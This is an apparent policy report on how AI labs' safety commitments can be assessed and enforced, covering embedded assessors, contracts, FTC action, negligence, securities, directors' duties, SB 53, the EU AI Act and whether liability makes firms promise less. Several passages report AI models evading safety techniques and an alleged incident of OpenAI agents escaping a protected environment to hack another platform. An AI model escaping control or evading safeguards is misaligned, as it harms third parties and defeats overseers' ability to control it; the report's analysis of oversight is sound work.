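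On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessment | Access | The lab's power over publication | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact | Is the risk from misaligned models low? |
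| METR's November review of Anthropic | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Is the risk from automated research low, and had the models crossed a threshold? |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto | How risky are Anthropic's models and practices? |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within each agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Depends on the scope |

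Redaction rights do less harm if readers know when a lab has used them. In the November review, METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

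Whether OpenAI has kept its word is disputed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz accepts that they plausibly do. They could satisfy the accord but not Altman's pledge because the accord is much vaguer. OpenAI has called the agreements a first phase, so it may expand access later.

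Most of this work assesses how dangerous the models are, not whether the lab followed its framework. A lab could publish every report on time, get every approval and still release a dangerous model if its tests were poor, while another could miss a deadline by three days without making anyone less safe. METR's expertise is much more useful for judging danger than for checking compliance, and a good accountant could probably handle most of the procedural checks.

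Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of verifying or auditing safety claims. In her view, companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a good objection to auditing whether a model is safe, but it applies much less to promises about who approves a report, when the company publishes it and what it redacts.

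An embedded team is well placed to check both because it can compare a framework's description of a safeguard with what staff do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such teams start with how labs monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority to be there and can order a bank to correct a problem, while METR works inside Anthropic with Anthropic's agreement.

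## Bringing a claim against an AI lab over its safety commitments

Outside assessors can report that a lab has departed from its framework, but they can't make it pay damages or withdraw a model. Courts and regulators sometimes can, and the legal routes used against insurers and lenders can also be used against labs.

Suppose a lab writes in its safety framework, "Before we release a new model, we will test whether it can carry out cyberattacks." It also tells business customers on a product page, "We test every model under our safety framework before release." In May, the lab releases a new model without the test because a competitor is about to launch. In June, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and in August, an engineer tells a newspaper about the missing test.

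The lab has broken its promise, and its product page is false. Its own records would show both, so the dispute would mostly be about who can bring a claim and what they lost.

| Route | Who could bring the claim | What they would rely on | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A customer whose contract requires the test | The contract's wording | Damages, or an end to the contract |
| Consumer protection | The FTC, a state attorney general, some subscribers | The product page | An order to stop, sometimes refunds |
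| Negligence | The hospital or its patients | The framework, as evidence of reasonable care | Damages |
| Securities | Investors, the SEC | The same claim in a registration statement or on the website | Investment losses, penalties |
| Corporate law | Shareholders, on the lab's behalf | The directors' duties | Money paid to the lab, new board procedures |
| AI-specific law | A state attorney general, the European Commission | The framework, or duties in the statute | Fines, and in Europe possibly withdrawal of the model |

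### Contracts with customers, governments and employees

Most customers accept a lab's standard terms. These commonly provide the product "as is", cap the lab's liability and state that they are the entire agreement. Under that last term, a safety framework published elsewhere on the lab's website would not be part of the contract.

A large buyer can avoid this problem by copying the promise into its own contract. A bank, for example, could require the lab to finish the cyberattack test and send the results before moving the bank to a new model. The bank would then only have to prove that the lab supplied the model without the test. If nothing went wrong at the bank, its damages would be small, so a right to cancel might be worth more. The contract should also specify the version of the framework, since labs revise these documents often.

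Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities in some business agreements, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit. But an indemnity covers only the kinds of loss it lists, so a customer would have to check whether it covers an attack made possible by a missing test.

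A government agency could demand the same test. If the lab falsely certified that it had run the test to get paid, it could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Governments can also refuse a lab's terms, so a lab that writes its safety limits into contracts may lose the customer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with the company in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

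If the lab then fires the engineer, the framework's promise of testing doesn't help her much, because the missing test didn't harm her. A promise not to retaliate against staff who report breaches, like the one in Anthropic's policy, is a better basis for a claim. Courts in many states treat specific promises in personnel policies as contract terms. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), however, the California Supreme Court indicated that a signed agreement allowing dismissal at any time would usually override such promises. The lab would also say that it fired her for giving confidential information to a newspaper. She would have been safer reporting to the state attorney general.

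A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the lab's safety promises has a weaker claim. US courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. He would have to show that the lab expected him to rely on that particular promise, and the lab could point out that it had always reserved the right to change the framework.

### Can the FTC enforce the White House pledges?

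The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* that the FTC can enforce some of the 2023 White House commitments, which commentators often called unenforceable. It reasons that the FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers in any medium, and that senior officials from each company publicly affirmed the commitments, which some companies also repeated on their own websites. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary program on transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Kelley Drye concedes that many of the pledges are vague or concern the future, but considers some specific enough to enforce already, including the promise to test models internally and externally.

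The difficulty is materiality, because few chatbot subscribers have read the pledges, and most people choosing between chatbots probably think about price and answer quality. Express claims are presumed to be material, but a lab could try to rebut that presumption with a survey of its customers.

The Privacy Shield cases weaken this objection, because few consumers knew what that program required either. But the program protected personal data, often that of the company's own customers, whereas testing a model for cyberattack abilities mainly protects strangers. Businesses that let a model work inside their networks have more reason to care about such testing, and the invented product page is aimed at them. The FTC would have a good case based on that page and a fairly weak one based on a White House pledge that the lab never mentioned to customers.

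The lab might also reply that its framework is voluntary. Anthropic calls its policy "a voluntary framework" on its website, and elsewhere Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That wording helps against a contract claim, because it suggests that the company agreed to nothing in exchange for payment, but it helps much less against a deception claim. The FTC acted against GeoCities for allegedly breaking its privacy policy, even though GeoCities didn't have to publish one.

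The FTC is already investigating the labs. On September 30, ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency had opened a broad inquiry into AI safety. The news came one day after the companies signed the White House accord, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). Two weeks later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

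*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the subpoenas run to 50 pages for each company and that on October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency wants marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. Its staff could then compare what the labs told customers with what their engineers did, which is the usual way to build a deception case. However, a demand for documents doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation.

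The FTC could also claim that the release was unfair. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC could bring this claim even if the lab had never published a safety commitment. However, it would have to show that the release itself caused the injury, which is harder than showing that a statement was false.

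Politics may affect these cases. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the investigation appears to confirm this. The district court that ruled for Anthropic in August had found the government's actions over the Pentagon dispute retaliatory. A lab accused of deception could argue that the FTC had singled it out for similar reasons, but the FTC's motive would not affect whether the claims on the lab's product page were true.

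### Negligence and the missing test

The hospital has no contract with the lab and never read the product page, so it would probably sue for negligence. The framework is evidence that the lab knew its models might help attackers and thought a test was feasible, so it would help the hospital show a lack of reasonable care, much as the bylaws did in *Darling*. Courts are often reluctant to blame a company for a stranger's deliberate crime, but the lab can hardly call this crime unforeseeable when its framework named it. If other large labs run similar tests before release, the hospital could also argue that the test is customary.

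Causation is a bigger problem. Suppose the experts agree that the test had a 70% chance of revealing the model's hacking ability and that, if it had, extra safeguards would have had a 60% chance of stopping this criminal. Testing would then have had a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of preventing the attack. The hospital would lose, because it has to show that the missing test more likely than not caused its loss. If the safeguards had an 80% chance of working, the figure would be 56% and the hospital could win. The lab would also argue that the criminal could have used a competitor's model.

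Many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. A hospital that lost only revenue during a computer outage might therefore recover nothing, but a patient injured because a machine stopped working could have a claim.

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how plaintiffs use a lab's safety documents. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before a Google announcement. In an amended complaint, they cited successive versions of OpenAI's guidelines for its models and alleged that the company had replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to keep the conversation going. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help.

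The allegation about the guidelines doesn't depend on OpenAI having broken them. The older version helps the parents because it suggests that OpenAI knew of the danger and once thought a stricter rule was workable. A negligence plaintiff can use a lab's framework in the same way, even if the lab followed it exactly. If the lab in the invented case had deleted the sentence about cyberattacks in April, it would have broken no promise in May, but the hospital's lawyers would still show the jury the deleted sentence.

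### What Anthropic told investors

Securities claims against labs became more practical in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A court would probably consider that phrase too general to support a claim by itself. The cover also includes statements that outsiders can check, such as that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove directors who together will make up a majority of the board. If the company had secretly agreed that the founders could block those choices, the sentence about the trust's authority would be a false or misleading statement of fact. The description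 of the trust's members as independent and financially disinterested is weaker grounds for a claim, because Anthropic writes only that the trust "is intended to operate" that way.

The filing also includes about 69,800 words on risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports. An investor who loses money when a model escapes its controls will struggle to claim that Anthropic hid the danger. But a warning that safeguards might fail doesn't disclose that a lab has skipped a test it claims to run.

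The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic promised investors fairly little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and he concludes from the filing that it would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally paused general releases of new advanced models. A shareholder who disliked the pause could try to argue that the filing had misled her by understating the company's willingness to slow down. She would have to show that Anthropic was already planning the pause when the registration statement took effect, because a company may change its mind afterward.

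### Section 11 damages at an $83 offer price

Suppose the invented lab also goes public at $83 a share, and its registration statement says, "We test every model under our safety framework before release." When investors sue, the shares are worth $58. Someone who bought 200 shares in the offering and still holds them starts with damages of $25 a share, or $5,000. If the lab proves that $15 of the fall came from a general drop in AI shares, she recovers $10 a share, or $2,000.

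Anthropic (2026) reported that its offering covered 1,127,000,000 shares, including the extra shares the underwriters chose to buy. In an offering of that size, damages of $10 per share would total about $11.3 billion. The actual figure would be lower because some buyers would already have sold at a profit.

The date of the missing test matters because liability under Section 11 depends on whether the sentence was false when the registration statement took effect, which for Anthropic was November 18. If the invented lab went public in July, after the May release, the sentence was false and investors wouldn't have to prove intent. If it went public in March, the sentence was true at the time, unless the lab had already skipped a test on an earlier model. If it was true, investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 over a later statement, such as the product page the lab left online in June,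 and prove scienter. Emails in which executives decided to skip the test would help them.

Buyers on the open market may also have trouble tracing their shares to the offering, as in *Slack*. Anthropic closed a private placement at the same time as its public offering, and early investors hold other shares that could reach the market later.

The lab's best defense would be that the false sentence didn't cause the loss. If the share price fell in June, when the hospital attack became public, the lab would say investors were reacting to the attack. That explanation would be much less convincing if the price fell in August, after the newspaper story. If xAI skipped a test, SpaceX could also argue that one missing test was immaterial to its shareholders, because the company also launches rockets and sells internet access.

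### Directors' duties and OpenAI's undertakings

Shareholders can also sue a lab's directors on the company's behalf. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, which was essential to the business. Testing for dangerous abilities could be just as essential to an AI lab. But if a lab's framework requires regular reports to the board, its directors are better protected than Blue Bell's were, unless they learned about the missing test and ignored it. Any money the shareholders recovered would go to the lab, so the hospital would get nothing.

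Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Members of the public can't sue to enforce this duty. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company can sue if together they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors are still protected from liability if they made an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. That protection might cover a board that skipped one safety test because of a competitor's launch.

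OpenAI has made more specific commitments. It began as a charity, and its nonprofit parent needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the company's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control and that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can stop a release even if the company's rules would allow it.

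OpenAI would not necessarily break these undertakings by skipping a test that its framework required, but it clearly would by releasing a model after the committee had ordered a halt. The attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could ask a court to enforce the agreements, but users and most donors could not. This route is unusually strong because it could stop a release before anyone is harmed, but it depends on two elected officials being willing to use it.

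Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, alleged in *Musk v. OpenAI* that its leaders had broken their promise to run it as a charity for everyone's benefit. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The result leaves open whether OpenAI had broken a promise, but it shows that people who wait years to sue over a lab's drift from its commitments may lose because of the delay.

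### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, mainly on grounds other than broken commitments. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the companies' own warnings and on recent incidents. It cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive putting the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic's admission to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

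The incidents began in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to notice. They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. The plaintiffs want a court order rather than money. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, says in its announcement *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) that the lawsuit aims to stop the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

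The companies' warnings are useful as evidence that they knew about the danger, but a warning isn't a promise that a company can break, so the plaintiffs still need a rule that the companies violated. Under the "unlawful" part of California's Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of another law. The plaintiffs write that the systems "are already autonomously breaking the law", which fits this approach, though a court would have to decide whether a company is responsible when its model commits a crime that nobody asked it to commit. The "unfair" part is a looser standard that gives judges more discretion.

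The nonprofits must also have lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement for organizations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), accepting that a group can meet it by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. A group that had already used its own resources to help victims of AI-driven attacks would have a decent argument.

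The remedy seems the hardest part. A judge could more easily order the invented lab to finish its cyberattack test before release than order five companies to stop developing dangerous AI. The lab wrote the testing rule itself, and everyone can tell whether it has complied. The broader order would require the judge to decide what counts as dangerous and to supervise all five companies. The suit was less than a month old in early December, so its allegations remain untested.

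### What AI-specific laws add

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, avoids some of these difficulties. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

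| Law | Is the lab's own framework binding? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Indirectly; the act imposes its own duties, and the code describes how to meet them | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

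If the hypothetical framework is the one the lab published under SB 53, the attorney general would only have to show that the lab released the model without the promised test, not that a customer read the commitment or that the test would have prevented the attack. The lab could dispute what the commitment meant, but it could not argue that the framework was voluntary.

The penalty is small, however. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lab would lose far more by delaying a release for two weeks than by paying the fine. The bad publicity probably matters more, as does the evidence the state would uncover, which investors and injured people could use in their own suits.

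A lab can also have more than one safety document, as Anthropic does with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to meet SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not violate the framework required by the statute. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risks, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The invented lab's product page might violate that ban whichever document contained the promise of testing.

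In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known allegation of a breach. OpenAI had classified its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting on its own against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not think this one could. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied.

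A court might have trouble resolving that dispute. A company can reasonably explain what it meant, but it would be worrying if labs could settle such questions after release by choosing the reading that suits them. The allegation also came from a private group, which can't sue for penalties under SB 53. Certain employees who work on these risks can bring their own claim if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation to the authorities or to appropriate people inside the company. That provision would not protect the hypothetical engineer's call to a newspaper.

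New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, so a lab could face penalties in both states for breaking the same promise after January 1. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days after discovery. Neither deadline helps much if a lab doesn't notice for days that its agents have escaped, as the nonprofits allege happened at OpenAI in July.

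In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The invented lab could therefore be in breach of the act even if its framework had never mentioned a test for cyberattacks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties, partly by writing and following a safety framework. Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

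The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. For a lab with annual revenue of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, or 1,800 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Either order could cost the hypothetical lab much more than a fine, particularly if its competitor had run the test and could keep selling.

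## Whether enforcement leads organizations to promise less

If customers, investors and regulators can all act against a lab for skipping a test it promised, the lab's lawyers may advise it to stop promising tests. This objection applies to every kind of written commitment, and it has four premises:

1. Liability attaches mainly to specific statements.
2. An organization can choose a vague statement instead, or say nothing.
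3. The threat of liability leads organizations to do this.
4. The public is worse off as a result.

If all four are true, enforcement punishes candid organizations and rewards silent ones.

The first premise is mostly right. Investors could sue over the injury rate Massey reported but not over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics. However, a specific statement carries little risk if it is true, and a hospital can be negligent without having published anything. The second premise is true of a lab's blog or an insurer's advertisements, but not of a lender that must give reasons for refusing credit or a large lab that must publish a framework under California's SB 53.

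Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which statements organizations remove. If an insurer deletes a false claim about its physicians, members lose only a false belief. But if the claim was true, members can no longer tell the insurer apart from a worse one, and its staff lose a standard they could cite to their managers.

### When a specific promise pays

The third premise is about incentives. Suppose an insurer expects the sentence "A physician reviews every denial" to bring in $4 million more profit a year than "We handle every claim with care." Its physicians currently skip many reviews. If someone proves this, the insurer will pay $20 million in settlements, penalties and legal fees.

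If the chance of detection is 10% a year, the expected liability is $2 million and the false promise is more profitable. At 30%, the expected liability is $6 million, so the insurer does better with the vague sentence. The two choices are equally profitable at 20%, where the expected liability equals the extra $4 million.

The insurer could also hire enough physicians to make the sentence true.

| Choice | Yearly gain at 10% detection | Yearly gain at 30% detection |
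|---|---|---|
| Promise reviews but skip many | $2 million | −$2 million |
| Promise reviews and do them, if hiring costs $3 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Promise reviews and do them, if hiring costs $5 million | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Use the vague sentence | $0 | $0 |

At 30%, the insurer keeps its promise if hiring costs $3 million, but makes the promise vague if hiring costs $5 million. Strong enforcement therefore leads organizations to drop promises that cost more to keep than customers will pay for them. This is a particular problem for AI labs' promises to run cyberattack tests, because the people those tests protect are strangers who pay the lab nothing.

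The table also assumes that an insurer that hires enough physicians never misses a review. If occasional misses cost it more than $1 million a year in expected liability, it would choose the vague sentence even though its practice is good. It could instead promise to review "at least 99% of denials", which is specific and easier to keep but might be less appealing in marketing.

### Nike's silence and return

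Nike stopped publishing corporate responsibility reports in October 2002, when it asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision that let Marc Kasky sue over its statements about factories. It published its next report in April 2005. Its chairman, Philip Knight, said the company had been "fairly quiet for the past three years" because of the lawsuit (Nike, 2005).

This is good evidence that a lawsuit can silence a company, but Nike's silence was temporary. In its new 108-page report, Nike admitted continuing problems with wages, working hours, harassment and freedom of association in the factories. It also published the names and locations of more than 700 factories, which made its claims easier to check. By then Proposition 64 barred suits like Kasky's, so nobody can tell whether Nike would have been as open if it had still faced them.

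AI labs are fairly comparable, since they also publish voluntary accounts of their own conduct. But a similar silence could do more damage in AI, because a lab can release several generations of models in under three years.

### Longer and vaguer privacy policies

Privacy policies have a longer record. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) analyzed 56,416 English-language policies from 1996 to 2021. The average length rose from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021. Part of the growth followed new laws. When the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, took effect in 2018, policies that mentioned it grew by 928 words in three months. The others grew by 159 words, which was not statistically significant.

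Wagner also counted words that make statements less clear, such as "mainly" and "significant". The median number per policy rose from 227 in March 2018 to 304 in June 2020, after California's privacy law had also taken effect. But the share of sentences containing such words kept rising slowly, as it had before, so the increase came from longer policies.

Belcheva, Ermakova and Fabian (2023), in *Understanding Website Privacy Policies*, analyzed a larger collection of about 910,000 policy snapshots from 108,499 websites. The share of sentences with at least one vague term, such as "may" or "generally", rose from 38% in 2001 to 47% in 2019. Policies that mentioned the GDPR had a slightly smaller share of clear sentences than the rest. This is weak evidence that the law made policies less clear, because companies that mention it may have more complicated data practices to describe.

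*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) compared 6,278 privacy policies before and after the GDPR, using several measures of compliance. On the average measure, 15.1% of the European policies improved and 10.3% got worse.

The best support for the objection comes from *Understanding Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016), which examined 261 policies in seven markets and found that companies were less likely to include terms that cost them money or constrained their behavior. Companies may omit such terms to avoid liability, but they may also omit them simply because keeping them is expensive.

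None of these studies compares companies the FTC sued with similar companies it didn't sue, so they don't isolate the effect of enforcement. They also apply poorly to safety frameworks, because the GDPR makes policies longer by requiring companies to disclose particular facts, whereas the objection is about voluntary promises. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that there is little research so far even on AI companies' privacy policies.

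### Companies that stopped publicizing climate goals

A more direct test came in June 2024, when Canada's Parliament passed Bill C-59, which required companies to support environmental claims about their business with an "internationally recognized methodology". Just before the bill became law, the Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, deleted everything on its website. In a statement quoted by Tri-City News, the group called the removal "a direct consequence of the new legislation". The bank RBC later dropped its $500 billion sustainable financing target and also cited the law, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Pathways Alliance pulled climate content as greenwashing rules tightened*.

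The effect was much smaller across large Canadian companies. Two studies covered companies in Canada's main share index, though they counted reports differently.

| | Millani | Torys |
|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | 211 | 217 |
| Published a sustainability report | 76%, up from 73% | 91%, down from 95% |
| Climate targets | 16% of companies with targets weakened them, 12% strengthened them | 39% had a net-zero target, down from 45% |
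| References to the law | 11 companies gave it as a reason for withholding or removing content | 24% of companies mentioned it |

*Perception vs. Reality* (2025), by the consulting firm Millani, found that all 11 companies were in mining, oil and similar industries, and that seven of them had published reports within the previous two years. If those seven had continued, 79% of companies would have had reports instead of 76%. Millani also noticed a more cautious tone and fewer forward-looking details.

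These companies faced other pressures besides the law. Torys' *Climate Disclosure At A Crossroads* (2025), a law firm's study, notes that 67% of the companies it surveyed had operations in the United States, where the Trump administration was attacking corporate climate goals. A company may also blame a law when it drops a target it was going to miss. Even so, the Canadian government conceded that the law had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

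Canada has since removed the requirement for a recognized methodology. Companies must still have adequate support for their claims, and KPMG (2026) argues that this general standard may leave them less certain about how much support is enough. If that is right, a looser rule could also discourage disclosure. The Pathways Alliance went silent before anyone had enforced the new rule, so uncertainty about a law can discourage disclosure as much as the penalties do.

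For AI, which companies stop disclosing may be more informative than the average effect. *More companies are reporting emissions even as actual reductions lag* (Bickis, 2025) describes a Queen's University study in which the share of companies reporting their emissions rose from 72% to 79% between 2021 and 2023. Weighted by market value, however, the share fell from 91% to 88% because several energy producers had removed their disclosures. There are only a few frontier AI labs, so the public would lose a lot of information if one of them did the same.

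### Whether legal exposure explains looser lab frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with narrower conditions. In its announcement, it attributed the change to thresholds that proved ambiguous, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. It also told Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that the decision reflected "heightened competition", but it did not mention lawsuits in either explanation.

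Outsiders have also mostly pointed to competition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that The Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, leaves out a lot but doesn't seem wrong. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's earlier policy both made exceptions for cases where competitors were less careful, which also fits this explanation because those exceptions had nothing to do with legal risk.

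Some evidence supports a legal explanation. Anthropic describes its new goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", wording that would help it in court, and it uses a separate document to meet its legal duties. SB 53 took effect less than two months before Anthropic changed the policy, but that timing doesn't show why it made the change. A company that doubted it could meet its goals would also call them nonbinding. Anthropic also added a promise to publish regular Risk Reports, and outsiders can check whether those appear on time. A company that mainly wanted to reduce its legal exposure would probably not have added such a promise.

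Competition and the difficulty of the safeguards are therefore better-supported explanations. Lawyers may still have influenced the wording. Internal drafts might show how much, but legal advice is normally privileged, so even a lawsuit might not reveal it.

### Keeping commitments specific, and what it costs

Large customers can insist on specific promises in their contracts, and an insurer covering a lab against lawsuits could ask for proof of testing before it sets a price. Investors also want details. Torys cites a survey in which nearly 90% of Canadian institutional investors advised companies to keep reporting material climate information voluntarily. But customers pay for the extra checks, and small ones rarely have the bargaining power to demand them. The promises may also be in confidential contracts that the public can't see.

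Regulators can make specific statements a condition of approval, and legislators can require organizations to publish them, as California does with SB 53. Organizations can then no longer stay silent, but they can still be vague. *Fighting the Fog*, a study of privacy disclosures under California's privacy law, found that the law had not done enough to eliminate vague wording, partly because some of its requirements were not specific enough and enforcement had been limited. A stricter law could specify exactly what to disclose, such as the percentage of denials that a physician reviewed. But legislators would then have to choose the right measure in advance, which is hard for AI models whose risks change every few months.

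A safe harbor could protect organizations that report their own failures in good faith. Suppose the insurer in the example finds that its physicians missed 2% of reviews, tells the regulator within 30 days and reopens those cases. If the regulator waives the penalty, the insurer has less reason to go back to the vague sentence. But the people harmed by the failure bear the loss if the protection also blocks their lawsuits. An insurer might also wait to report a failure until it learns that a newspaper is about to publish the story. Lawmakers could limit both problems by waiving only government penalties, and only for failures that outsiders haven't yet discovered.

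Alberta's approach could be much broader. In December 2025 it changed its securities law so that regulations can shield companies from liability for information, including climate information, that they disclose or leave out while trying to comply with that law. Dentons, a law firm, expects any such regulations to protect companies better against regulators than against private claims. Protection this broad could encourage companies to say more, but investors would have less reason to believe them.

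Courts and regulators could also focus on concealment and leave openly announced changes alone. The FTC already does this to some extent. In 2023 it alleged that a genetic testing company had changed its privacy policy retroactively without properly telling customers or getting their consent. The company paid $75,000 and had to destroy DNA samples it had kept for more than 180 days, according to Crowell's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law*.

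Under such a rule, organizations could make ambitious promises knowing they could revise them later. But they could escape a promise by announcing its end just before it became expensive to keep. Requiring 90 days' notice would give customers time to leave. It would do little for a hospital that relied on a lab's cyberattack tests, because the hospital may not be a customer and can't opt out of being attacked.
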